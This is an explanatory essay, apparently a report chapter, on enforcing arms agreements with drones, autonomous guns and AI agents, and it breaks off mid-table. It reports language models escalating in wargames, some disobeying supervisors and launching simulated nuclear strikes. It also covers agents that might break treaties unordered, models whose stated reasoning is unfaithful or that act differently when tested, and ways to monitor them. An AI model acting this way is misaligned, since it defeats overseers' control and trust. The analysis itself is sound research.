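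South Korea responded by lowering the tension. Aliyeva's *South Korea to jail unauthorized drone launches into North Korea* reports that the unification minister and later the president, Lee Jae Myung, expressed regret, and that parliament made unauthorised drone flights near the border punishable by prison. Kim Yo-jong called Lee "frank and broad-minded". A day later, another North Korean official said the core of her statement was a warning, according to Yonhap's *N. Korean official says Kim Yo-jong's statement on S. Korea*.

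In July 2026 the South Korean military mistook a US Marine Corps drone for an intruder. The Marine Corps was training with South Korean marines when the military detected the drone near the inter-Korean border and could not tell whether it had come from the North. Residents of Cheorwon received an alert to take shelter, according to Anadolu's *US military drone triggers evacuation near inter-Korean border* (2026).

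The Korea Times' *Military seeks closer coordination with US forces after drone misidentification* (2026) traces the mistake to a text message that the Americans had sent to a South Korean officer the day before. The message mentioned only an altitude that South Korea had already approved, but an attached photo of a document gave the drone's real altitude. The officer did not pass this on, and the Americans had not obtained the formal approval they needed. If South Korea had reacted as it did in 2022, it would have sent drones into North Korea because of an American drone.

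### The drone that Iran shot down

On 20 June 2019 an Iranian missile destroyed an unarmed American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries but called them off that evening. He said he had learned that about 150 people would probably die, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. The United States imposed more sanctions and reportedly carried out a cyberattack instead.

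Iran seems to have seen the same difference. One of its commanders said that an American patrol aircraft with 35 people on board had been flying nearby and that Iran had chosen not to shoot at it.

Six months later a rocket killed an American contractor in Iraq. The United States blamed an Iranian-backed militia and bombed it, and the militia's supporters attacked the American embassy in Baghdad. An American drone then killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and Iran fired missiles at bases housing American troops. That night an Iranian air-defence crew on high alert shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board.

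The contrast fits the idea that governments respond more violently to a death than to the loss of a machine. But tension had grown in those six months, so the contractor's death may not explain the whole difference. Leaders can also hold back after a death. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet missile crew shot down an American spy plane and killed its pilot, but President Kennedy decided not to bomb the missile site.

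### Wargames with human players

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg tried to isolate the effect of having a person on board. National security professionals played through a crisis in which a rival shot down one of their side's aircraft. Some groups lost a drone and others lost a crewed aircraft in an otherwise similar scenario. The groups that lost a crewed aircraft chose more forceful responses. He found support for the same pattern in a survey experiment and in historical cases.

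Only a handful of groups can play a game like this, so it is more useful for studying how players reason than for measuring how often they retaliate. The players also faced no pressure from the public. Grieving families and hostile newspapers might have made the difference larger, while having to explain to voters why they had not retaliated for the loss of an expensive drone might have made it smaller.

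*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND study by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, used a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia in which the opposing sides had autonomous forces. Players changed how much their machines could do without approval to signal resolve, a little like Kahn's driver throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken. The speed of the machines then led to escalation that the players had not intended. The study also suggests that crewed forces may deter an attack better than uncrewed ones.

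This was a single game, and its designers decided how fast the machines reacted. The danger it showed is plausible, but another group with the same machines might have left them on manual settings.

### Language models as national leaders

Rivera and colleagues (2024) replaced the human players with language models. Eight copies of the same model each led a fictional country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to a nuclear attack. Another model described the consequences. The team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, running each one ten times in each of three starting situations: peace, an invasion and a cyberattack.

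All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and nuclear attacks were rare, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. These models are now obsolete, but a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer ones. In Fujimoto and Benz's summary of that study, some models disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not remove the problem.

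Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 simulated nuclear crises in early 2026 between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of them. None of the models surrendered or made a full concession, however badly it was losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it knew time was running out.

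Payne's 95 per cent figure does not predict how often real crises would go nuclear. His scenarios were severe confrontations between nuclear powers, and they were recognisably simulations in which nobody would die. He had also built accidents into the game, so a model's action could turn out more violent than the one it selected. His finding about deadlines is more relevant to enforcement. If it holds for other systems, an ultimatum could make an AI adviser more dangerous when a crisis is at its most serious.

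Lamparth and colleagues compared teams simulated by language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The simulated teams' choices broadly matched the experts', but they could be more aggressive and changed with details of the scenario. In a 2025 CSIS benchmark, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended escalation less often than several other models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B. Aggression therefore depends on the model and the instructions, so an enforcer would have to test the exact system it planned to use.

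None of these experiments tested a gun at a boundary. They can show ways a crisis might escalate, but not how often that would happen.

### Whether machines calm a crisis or inflame it

Shugart (2024) argues in *Uncrewed but Confident* that uncrewed aircraft and ships can help contain escalation, because two governments can damage each other's machines to make a point and then step back without a death to avenge. The loss of the drone to Iran supports this, as does the March 2023 incident in which a Russian fighter struck an American drone over the Black Sea. The United States protested and kept flying but did not retaliate by force.

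The opposing argument is that governments act more recklessly when they have less to lose. A government that would not risk a pilot over Pyongyang may risk ten drones. If the courts are right about Yoon, he used drones because he wanted a fight. Both arguments can be true, since each drone flight may be less likely to cause a war while governments order many more of them. If a crewed flight carried a 2 per cent risk of a serious clash and a drone flight 0.5 per cent, drones would lower the total risk only when governments flew fewer than four times as many flights.

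Using machines for enforcement reduces the pressure to escalate mostly on the enforcer's side, because the enforcer loses only equipment when a violator destroys its gun. If the gun kills members of the violator's patrol, nothing in Lin-Greenberg's games suggests that their government would forgive the deaths because a machine had caused them. It might even be angrier that the enforcer had risked nobody. The calming effect is therefore strongest for unarmed surveillance drones and weakest for guns.

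Speed makes escalation worse. In May 2020, South Korean soldiers took 32 minutes to return fire from North Korea. In that time, automated guns on both sides could have exchanged 384 shots if they had fired in turn, one shot every five seconds.

CNAS suggests a "shoot-second" rule under which an autonomous system fires only if someone fires at it first. This could be stable if everyone followed the rule, but a sensor can mistake thunder or a hunter's rifle for an attack. If 100 guns along a line each made that mistake once in ten years, they would fire in error ten times a year.

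The length of the exchange depends on how likely each shot is to draw another. If that probability is *p*, the expected number of shots is 1 + *p* + *p*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *p*). The exchange averages two shots if *p* is 50 per cent, ten if it is 90 per cent and 100 if it is 99 per cent. If both sides' guns always return fire, it continues until equipment fails or the ammunition runs out.

### Pauses, warnings and hotlines

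A pause can stop this escalation. Suppose the enforcer's guns lock after one reply and only a person can unlock them. A gun that starts an exchange by mistake would then fire at most twice, the mistaken shot and one reply, whatever the other side does. An attacker could exploit the lock by provoking a shot and then advancing, so soldiers would have to be ready to take over. The cancelled strike on Iran suggests that a longer pause is also useful, since the delay gave Trump time to learn, or at least consider, how many people would die.

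Graduated force means warning first, then firing to disable, and firing to kill only as a last resort. Broadcasts and warning shots were enough to turn back the North Korean workmen who crossed the line in June 2024. Gunfire can disable a ship by hitting its rudder or engine, or a truck by hitting its engine, but a machine gun cannot reliably disable a person without killing them.

Warnings work only if the other side recognises them. In October 1962 the US Navy was enforcing an imposed limit on arms by blockading Cuba to keep out Soviet missiles. It dropped small practice charges to signal Soviet submarines to surface. Washington had told Moscow about the signal, but the submarine crews apparently were never told. According to a crew member's later account, the captain of one submarine thought that war had begun and ordered his men to prepare a nuclear torpedo, until another officer helped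 to calm him. Other crew members disputed parts of this account, but the failure to pass on the signal was dangerous even if those parts are wrong.

Because of the crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty during the Six-Day War in June 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate, not to join the war.

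A hotline works only if the other side answers and is honest. In Syria in February 2018, American officers called their Russian counterparts when a force advanced on a base that housed American troops. The Russians said the force was not theirs, and American aircraft and artillery killed many of its members, including Russian mercenaries. The line probably helped the two regular armies avoid each other, but it did not stop the battle. North Korea stopped answering its direct lines to South Korea in April 2023. It has kept using a separate line to the UN Command, which it called in October 2024 to announce construction work near the border so that nobody would misread it.

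Joint commissions can settle disputes more slowly, as one did in the Sinai. Korea's armistice commission no longer does this because North Korea stopped taking part in the 1990s. The UN Command investigates without the North, which rejects the findings. The command also takes direction from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. *UNC's future plan on NK mine blast issue under wraps* (Yi, 2026) reports that the command would not disclose its next steps after the 2026 mine explosions.

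### Agreements on dangerous incidents

The best-known model for rules of behaviour is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. Their warships and aircraft had been practising attacks on each other, and some had collided. Cohn, writing for the Stimson Center, explains that either side could have mistaken a mock attack for a real one. Without limiting the number of ships on either side, the agreement required commanders to keep clear of each other, barred them from aiming guns and missiles at the other side's ships in mock attacks, and set up yearly meetings between the navies to review complaints.

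Sean Lynn-Jones called the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement a quiet success in 1985 because serious incidents had become rarer. Better relations between the superpowers in the early 1970s may explain part of the decline, but the two navies kept meeting under it after relations worsened again. The agreement could not prevent a deliberate collision. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the Soviet Union objected to their route, though neither side opened fire.

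Rules can also limit violence after restraint fails. India and China had agreed not to use firearms near their disputed border. When their soldiers fought there in June 2020, they used clubs and stones, and at least 20 Indians and four Chinese died. Shugart thinks such agreements may have prevented more deaths. Autonomous guns on that border would have removed this protection.

The evidence from Korea is weaker. Bosack lists no incursion between the 2018 ban on drones near the demarcation line and December 2022, but his list also has a three-year gap before the ban. In 2026 the UN Command cited the invalidation of the 2018 agreement when it refused civilian projects access to the Demilitarized Zone, according to The Korea Times' *Key gov't-led DMZ projects remain stalled as UNC denies clearance* (2026). South Korea now wants to restore part of the agreement, including no-fly zones, as KBS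 World's *Kim Yo-jong 'Highly Appreciates' Seoul's Statement on Drone Incursions* reports.

CNAS proposes an incidents agreement for autonomous systems. Governments would announce deployments in disputed areas, set up a hotline and agree on how their machines should behave. They could mark each machine with lights or radio signals to show how autonomous it is, and keep the machines out of some places, including demilitarised zones. Other governments could watch whether the machines followed the rules, so inspectors would not need to read the software.

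Existing agreements leave gaps that such a treaty could fill. Shugart writes that the Russian pilot's manoeuvres would have violated the 1972 agreement if the American drone over the Black Sea had carried a crew. A 2014 understanding between the United States and China discourages shining lasers at people, but not blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its link. Shugart also suggests a signal for a machine that has "gone rogue", so that the other side knows its owner has lost control. A violator might send that signal falsely, but doing so would invite everyone else to destroy the machine.

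CNAS acknowledges that incidents between American and Chinese forces continued despite several agreements. Enforcement adds another difficulty, because a state under enforcement may not want the enforcer's guns to become safer or more predictable. The risk of an incident is one of its few means of getting them removed. The Soviet and American navies, by contrast, could harass each other equally, so both gained from stopping. The enforcer could still publish what its guns will fire at, how they warn people and whom to call after a shot, so that the other side's soldiers at least know how to avoid being killed near the line.

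## Which law applies to a shot fired in enforcement, and who answers for it

An enforcer that publishes what its guns will fire at must also be able to show that firing is lawful. Two bodies of law could govern the shot, and they set very different conditions for killing someone.

International humanitarian law, or the law of war, governs armed conflict. Soldiers may attack an enemy fighter because he is a fighter, even if he is asleep or walking away. They must spare him if he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. They may not attack civilians who take no direct part in the fighting, and in case of doubt they must treat a person as a civilian.

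Under human rights law, which governs policing, the danger a person poses when force is used matters more than who he is. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, states that force must be necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate, and that lethal force must be a last resort to protect life. Under UN principles from 1990, officers should also normally give a clear warning and enough time to obey it.

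### The law during a ceasefire

A ceasefire can stop the fighting without legally ending the war. Korea has had an armistice since 1953 but no peace treaty, so some lawyers think the law of war still covers a shot fired across the armistice line. Others think police standards apply until sustained fighting resumes, because there has been none for decades. Human rights law also applies in wartime, but lawyers then usually rely on the law of war to decide which killings are arbitrary.

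A case from Cyprus suggests how a court might decide which law applies. A UN buffer zone divides the island, which has had a ceasefire since 1974 and no peace treaty. In June 1996 gunfire from the Turkish side killed Stelios Panayi, an unarmed 19-year-old Greek Cypriot soldier who had entered the zone. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkey had violated his right to life. Although Panayi was a soldier, the court asked whether the force had been absolutely necessary.

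That court has authority only over European states that accept it. The United States has long argued that the main UN human rights treaty does not bind it outside its territory, so an American-led force might reject the police standard in a zone abroad.

A ceasefire agreement can be stricter than the law of war. The Korean armistice forbids any hostile act within, from or against the demilitarised zone, so a shot that is lawful in war may still violate the armistice. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, the permitted response to a violation depends on who committed it. If one party seriously violates an armistice, the other may renounce it and, in an emergency, resume fighting at once. If private individuals violate it on their own initiative, the injured side may only demand compensation or the punishment of the offenders. A sensor that detects a man crossing a line cannot show whether a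 party sent him or he acted on his own, so it cannot establish which of these rules applies.

### An armed man in the zone

If a man with a rifle walks into a demilitarised zone and keeps walking after a loudspeaker orders him to stop, what the guards may do depends on which law applies and on what he does next.

| What the man does | Law of war | Human rights law |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps walking, rifle on his back | Guards may shoot an enemy soldier, but not a civilian or someone whose status is in doubt | Guards may not shoot; they can warn him again and send a patrol |
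| Aims at a patrol | Guards may shoot | Guards may shoot if nothing less will stop him in time |
| Aims at a gun with nobody near it | Guards may shoot, probably even if he is a civilian | Guards normally may not shoot, because no life is in danger |
| Turns and runs home | Guards may shoot an enemy soldier | Guards normally may not shoot |
| Drops the rifle and raises his hands | Guards may not shoot | Guards may not shoot |

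His silence proves little under either law. He may be deaf, lost, defecting or unable to understand the language. His rifle doesn't establish his status either, since hunters also carry rifles.

The third row poses a problem for South Korea's plan to build guard posts without soldiers. With no soldiers at the post, the gun has nobody nearby to protect, which removes most of the grounds for shooting under the police standard. The gun's owner could argue that the man threatens people farther back. But if the man needs 20 minutes to reach them, the threat is not yet imminent and a patrol has time to meet him.

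### Whether a machine could meet these standards

Maya Brehm's *Defending the Boundary* (2017), a briefing for the Geneva Academy, examined autonomous weapons that guard lines and places under human rights law as well as the law of war. Most legal writing at the time focused on the law of war. Brehm concluded that outside combat, a person must be actively and personally involved in every use of force. The law of war leaves more room, but people must still limit each attack in space and time and supervise closely enough to notice when circumstances change. On her analysis, a gun could lawfully shoot the man with the rifle without a human decision only if the law of war applied.

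Human Rights Watch wants to ban all autonomous weapons that target people. It argues that software may misread a face or a tone of voice and cannot talk someone out of a confrontation. A person may also not know how to behave in front of a machine, which could mistake their fear for a threat.

Human Rights Watch also thinks it unlikely that a machine will ever read people as well as a human does. This is the weakest part of its case, since software is improving quickly and an operator watching a thermal image can't see a face clearly either. The argument that shooting must be a last resort is stronger, because a gun cannot search a man, arrest him or lead him to safety. Neither can a remote weapon station, so a human in the loop will not meet the police standard unless someone is close enough to do something other than shoot.

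The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes limiting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A tank remains a military object, whereas a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon. This limit would suit arms control quite well, because many agreements restrict tanks and missiles. Under the ICRC's rule, an autonomous weapon could attack a forbidden tank but not a person carrying a rifle.

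Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough, according to Al-Monitor's *Progress rules lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed says chair Geneva talks* (2026). At a September meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for further restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. A former American delegate explains in Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* that sceptical governments don't want to give up weapons that might give them a military advantage or hit fewer civilians. The United States also objects that "meaningful human control" means different things to different states.

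The argument is reasonable for a battlefield, where the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. It is weaker for a ceasefire line, where governments may disagree about which existing law applies. It is also less permissive than it sounds, because existing law includes human rights law, which, where it applies, already forbids most of the shots in the table.

### What a mandate permits

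A mandate determines whether the enforcer may use force at all. It does not make every person in the zone a lawful target.

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The Council can authorise force without the target state's consent, usually for a stated purpose. In June 1993, for example, it let states use air power in and around Bosnia's safe areas to support the UN force there. The law of war still applies even when a resolution allows "all necessary means".

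A state can also consent to a foreign force on its territory. That force may then do what the agreement provides for as long as the consent lasts. By consenting, a government can give up some of its own sovereign rights, but it cannot waive an individual's right to life.

Without authorisation or consent, a violation of an arms control treaty does not by itself justify an attack. If the violation is serious, the injured state may suspend or end the treaty. It may also take countermeasures, such as freezing assets, but these may not involve force. The only remaining justification for force is self-defence, which requires an armed attack. In 1986 the International Court of Justice distinguished an armed attack from a "mere frontier incident". One man crossing a border with a rifle can fairly be described as a frontier incident, so guards may protect themselves from him, but their government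 may not attack his country in response.

The strikes on Iran in June 2025 had neither Security Council authorisation nor Iran's consent, so their legality depended on self-defence. Many international lawyers rejected that justification, since a bomb Iran might build later was not an armed attack.

### When the agreement does not mention machines

Bosack's advice to write uncrewed systems into agreements matters most for an enforcer on another country's territory. On its own side of a dividing line, a state can rely on the general principle that it may do what no rule forbids, but a foreign enforcer has only the powers that the mandate or the host gives it. If the text does not provide for an armed machine, the host can say it never agreed to one. Lawyers also interpret a treaty in light of its purpose, and a permanently installed gun is hard to reconcile with a zone meant to be free of weapons.

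Such disputes can last for years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 banned the development and testing of space-based missile defences. In 1985 the Reagan administration argued that the ban did not cover systems based on new technologies such as lasers. Several of the treaty's American negotiators disagreed, and the United States formally returned to the stricter interpretation only in 1993. Nobody died in that dispute, but one about a gun in a buffer zone might begin only after the gun had killed someone.

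### Who is responsible

Suppose the gun kills the man, and he turns out to be a shepherd. An international organisation ran the force, one country supplied the supervising soldier, and a company built the gun.

**The contributing state.** A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if they exceed their orders, and a claimant usually does not have to prove that anyone meant to break the law. Using a machine does not change this. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), states that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

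Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2011, an international organisation is responsible for the conduct of troops a state lends it if it has effective control over that conduct. The state and the organisation can share responsibility. After the Srebrenica massacre, the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands responsible for the deaths of three men whom Dutch peacekeepers had sent out of their compound. In 2019 it also held the country liable for 10 per cent of the losses of the families of about 350 other men. The courts had already dismissed the families' claim against the UN because the UN has immunity.

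It is harder to say who has effective control over an autonomous gun. If the organisation wrote the firing rule and the soldier had only four seconds to stop the gun, the organisation arguably controlled the shot more than the soldier's government did. Contributing states could avoid years of litigation by agreeing in advance who will pay.

Commanders can be guilty of a crime if they order an unlawful attack, or if they should have known that their troops were committing crimes and failed to act. Criminal courts usually require some guilty state of mind, so an honest mistake is seldom a war crime. After American pilots shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994, only one officer, from the radar aircraft, faced a court martial, and it acquitted him.

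A manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product, but military contractors have strong legal defences. Relatives of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that helped build the Aegis system on the warship that shot the plane down. An American appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because the ship had been in combat. That defence might fail for a gun used to police a quiet buffer zone.

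### Whether autonomy leaves a gap

Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would create an accountability gap. Prosecutors would find it very hard to convict an operator for the unpredictable acts of a machine the operator did not understand, and victims would struggle to sue its programmers.

The East German border cases show that people who install an automatic weapon can still be held criminally responsible for the deaths it causes. For years the border had mines and fence-mounted devices that fired when someone touched a wire. After reunification, German courts convicted the former defence minister Heinz Kessler and his deputy Fritz Streletz over deaths at the border. This was possible only because East Germany had collapsed. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the convictions in 2001 and criticised the automatic and indiscriminate effect of the mines and firing devices.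 The two men had helped run a system designed to kill people who tried to cross, though they had not chosen the individual victims.

The gap is more plausible when a weapon does something nobody could reasonably have foreseen. There may then be no one to convict, though the state can still owe compensation. The same happens after purely human mistakes, as with the helicopters. Autonomy can make the problem worse by dividing the decision among more people and making it harder to establish what any of them should have known.

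Test results would make it easier to hold someone responsible for a mistaken attack. If tests show that a gun mistakes one shepherd in 1,000 for an attacker, and it encounters shepherds 3,000 times a year, its commander should expect about three mistaken attacks a year. The people who approved the gun could not then call those attacks unforeseeable. But victims would still need the records and a court able to hear their claims. Whether a person or a machine fired, secrecy can keep the records from them and immunity can block their claims.

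### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed special rules for autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision that nearly all the others want.

In September 2026 the group of experts adopted a set of elements for a possible instrument, including a definition of lethal autonomous weapons and a requirement for human control and judgment. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained on 4 September that the definition depends on what a system can do, not what it was designed for. The Super aEgis II would therefore presumably meet the definition, whichever mode its customers use.

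The elements are not law. Türkiye accepted them on the understanding that they create no new obligations and do not require constant direct human control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text in the final days. The text no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Investigators would need explainability and traceability to establish why a gun had fired.

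The chair also removed a paragraph on making and acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some states rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, and the chair feared that using "should" instead would weaken duties states already had.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ran into the early hours of the 21st. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* reports that the United States had suggested spending five years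 on non-binding guidelines instead.

The compromise gives the experts until the end of 2028 to prepare an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)).

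The elements cover armed conflict but not policing. The December 2025 draft required human control to ensure compliance with "international law, in particular" the law of war. When presenting the adopted version, the chair spoke of international law "applicable in armed conflict", according to the United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch considers the text limited to the law of war. Anews reports that the experts' new mandate also concerns how to apply the law of war. The convention applies only to armed conflicts, so a protocol to it would probably have the same limit unless states agreed otherwise.

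A multinational force fighting a state's army would be in an armed conflict, and rules built on these elements would bind the countries contributing to the force. The rules would not bind the UN itself, because only states can join the convention. They might not cover a gun guarding a quiet ceasefire line, which gives the gun's owner a reason to say that the war is over. But the owner would have to say that the war is still going on if it wanted to shoot intruders for being enemy soldiers.

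A treaty could close this loophole by applying "under any circumstances". Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) points out that the treaties on chemical weapons and landmines use this phrase to ban those weapons in peace as well as war. Supporters could negotiate such a treaty outside the convention, perhaps through the UN General Assembly, where in an October committee vote 163 states backed a call for negotiations. No single government could veto it there, but the United States and Russia could refuse to join.

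## Proposals to let advanced AI enforce agreements

Rival governments often fail to reach agreements that would leave both better off, because neither can be sure the other will keep its promises. Some researchers who expect AI to become far more powerful think it could solve this problem. An AI system would judge whether each side was complying and carry out penalties that both had accepted in advance, and neither government could talk it out of doing so. Nobody has built such a system. Other proposals give AI a smaller role, such as refusing illegal orders or cutting off a violator's computer chips.

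### Why rivals might want an AI enforcer

The argument starts from a puzzle about war that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. War destroys things, so there is almost always a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose countries A and B both want a territory, A has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. From fighting, A can expect 56 per cent of the territory's original value (0.7 × 0.8), and B can expect 24 per cent (0.3 × 0.8). Any division that gives A between 56 and 76 per cent is better for both countries than war.

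Disarmament can ruin such a deal. If B gives up enough weapons to raise A's chance of winning to 96 per cent, war becomes worth about 77 per cent to A. That is more than B would ever have conceded, so A has a reason to break whatever deal they made. B can foresee this, so it keeps its weapons.

Within a country, courts and police make promises believable. Rival states have never trusted a world body with enough power to enforce agreements between them. Proponents argue that an AI enforcer might succeed because its makers could give it fixed rules that it would keep applying, whereas a human institution changes with its staff and politics. It would be a version of Schelling's automatic punishment that could weigh evidence before acting.

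In the most ambitious version, AI systems also negotiate the deal. By then they would be running much of each country's army and economy, so leaders would already trust the systems recommending the deal, which would later enforce it. The systems could reassure each other in ways that diplomats cannot, such as by inspecting each other's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) or jointly training a new model to act as the enforcer. Leaders would not have to understand the details, only prefer the deal to the alternative, which might be a preventive war or falling hopelessly behind within months.

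This needs several things to be true.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Governments let their AI systems bargain | A country may have built its systems never to make such deals |
| The systems can check each other well enough | A model's weights do not reveal how it will behave, and one side could sabotage a jointly trained model |
| Leaders trust the systems, and are right to | The systems recommending the deal would gain power under it |
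| Both sides would rather share than fight | A side that wants the other to suffer gains from the destruction |
| There is time to make a deal | One side may gain a decisive lead first |
| The systems serve whole countries | If they serve only the leaders, the leaders could divide everything among themselves |

Trust is the weakest point of these proposals. A leader may have good reason to rely on a system that has managed supplies well for years, but that record is poor evidence of how it would use force against the leader's own country on a rival's behalf. As supporters point out, people have made treaties and contracts work without being able to read each other's minds, but people can usually revise a bad treaty. Supporters expect small AI-enforced deals to grow into comprehensive and permanent ones, and those would need much stronger assurance.

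### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

The legal article *Treaty-Following AI* makes a more modest proposal. Each government would build its own AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to follow orders unless an order would break a particular treaty. Enforcement would then happen inside each country and would not require military strikes. If a general ordered a forbidden deployment, the army's own software would refuse to arrange it.

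The article sets out the steps an agent might follow. For example, an agent might manage transport for an army limited to 75 tanks in a border strip, the number Sinai II allowed each side. The strip already holds 74 when an officer orders two more moved in, one of them without an engine.

1. The agent looks for treaty problems in the order and in its own plan for carrying it out. Two more tanks would make 76.
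2. It finds the clause that the order might breach and works out the plausible readings. A tank without an engine may or may not count.
3. If the text does not settle the matter, it consults other relevant law or the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty, and ranks the readings.
4. It estimates the chance of a breach and compares this with the legal risk that the treaty allows. Here the chance might be 30 per cent and the limit 5 per cent.
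5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and may suggest something lawful, such as sending one tank. Otherwise it goes ahead.

Fully analysing every action would take a lot of computing power, so agents might use stored answers to common questions and analyse only the doubtful cases.

Ordinary AI agents could make treaties harder to keep, which is one reason to want treaty-following ones. Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, leak them to the press or worry about prosecution. An agent built only for loyalty would do none of this. It might even break a treaty without orders because it calculated that its government would benefit. Other governments, unable to tell whether anyone had ordered the violation, might assume someone had. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which people behaved more dishonestly when they delegated tasks to AI, and in which machines complied with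 requests to cheat far more often than people did.

The proposal restrains only the agents, however. A government could give the forbidden job to soldiers or to an agent it had never declared. In the 1990s Iraqi officials hid documents and turned inspectors away in person, and software that followed treaties would not have stopped them. Refusals by AI agents would matter more in an army that could barely operate without AI.

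The agent's mistakes would be failures to act, which would usually do less harm than a mistaken shot. But if an agent wrongly refused to move air-defence missiles during an attack, many people could die.

### Who interprets the treaty and who checks the agent

An agent could interpret the treaty using the rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. It would start with the ordinary meaning of the words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. It would also consider later agreements between the parties, how they have applied the treaty, and other relevant international law. If the meaning were still unclear, it could turn to the records of the negotiations.

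AI was already fairly good at such work in 2025, when researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in an international law competition for students. The judges gave the arguments average to superior marks but found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation.

An AI agent could interpret a treaty skillfully without being neutral. Government lawyers tend to choose whichever defensible reading suits their government, and governments would probably want their agents to do the same. Two armies' agents might then disagree about the tank without an engine. An opponent could also plant false evidence of how states have applied the treaty. A pro-Russian network of websites has published as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence AI models, and tests found that leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. Agents that relied only on authenticated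 records would be harder to fool.

The alternative is to let a human tribunal make the final decision. It could rule on hypothetical cases in advance, so that both sides' AI agents worked from the same answers. Ruling in advance seems the better choice for weapons, since no tribunal can hear a dispute in the seconds before an attack. The main risk is that governments may leave the treaty if they think the tribunal has strayed from what they agreed.

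Each government also needs to know that the other's agents still follow the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests comparing the weights of a running model with those of an approved version. Inspectors could monitor a data centre's energy use for signs of computation that the agent's written reasoning does not account for. Agents could also connect regularly to a certified server that audits a random sample of their decisions.

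*Toward Algorithmic Disarmament* proposes zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to show that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. A government could use one to show that its model meets agreed constraints without giving away military secrets. But a proof about one model would not cover a second model in a hidden data centre, and inspectors would have to check every new version.

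An agent's written reasoning is also weak evidence. Models sometimes give a justification that does not match how they reached their answer, and some behave differently when they recognise a test. A sophisticated agent might conclude that the treaty binds only states and not AI agents, a loophole the parties could close by naming the agents in the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* describes today's agents as probably still "too brittle, unreliable, and technically limited" for direct use, and favours guarantees that independent human experts keep final authority over interpretation.

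### Force in the draft agreements on superintelligence

Researchers have also drafted agreements to limit AI itself, and some of these deal directly with force. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, fear that superintelligence, or AI that is substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, could wipe out humanity.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence until it is safe. The agreement would ban using more than 10²⁴ computing operations to train a model, and require monitoring of any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

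An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two versions differ mainly in who governs.

| | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
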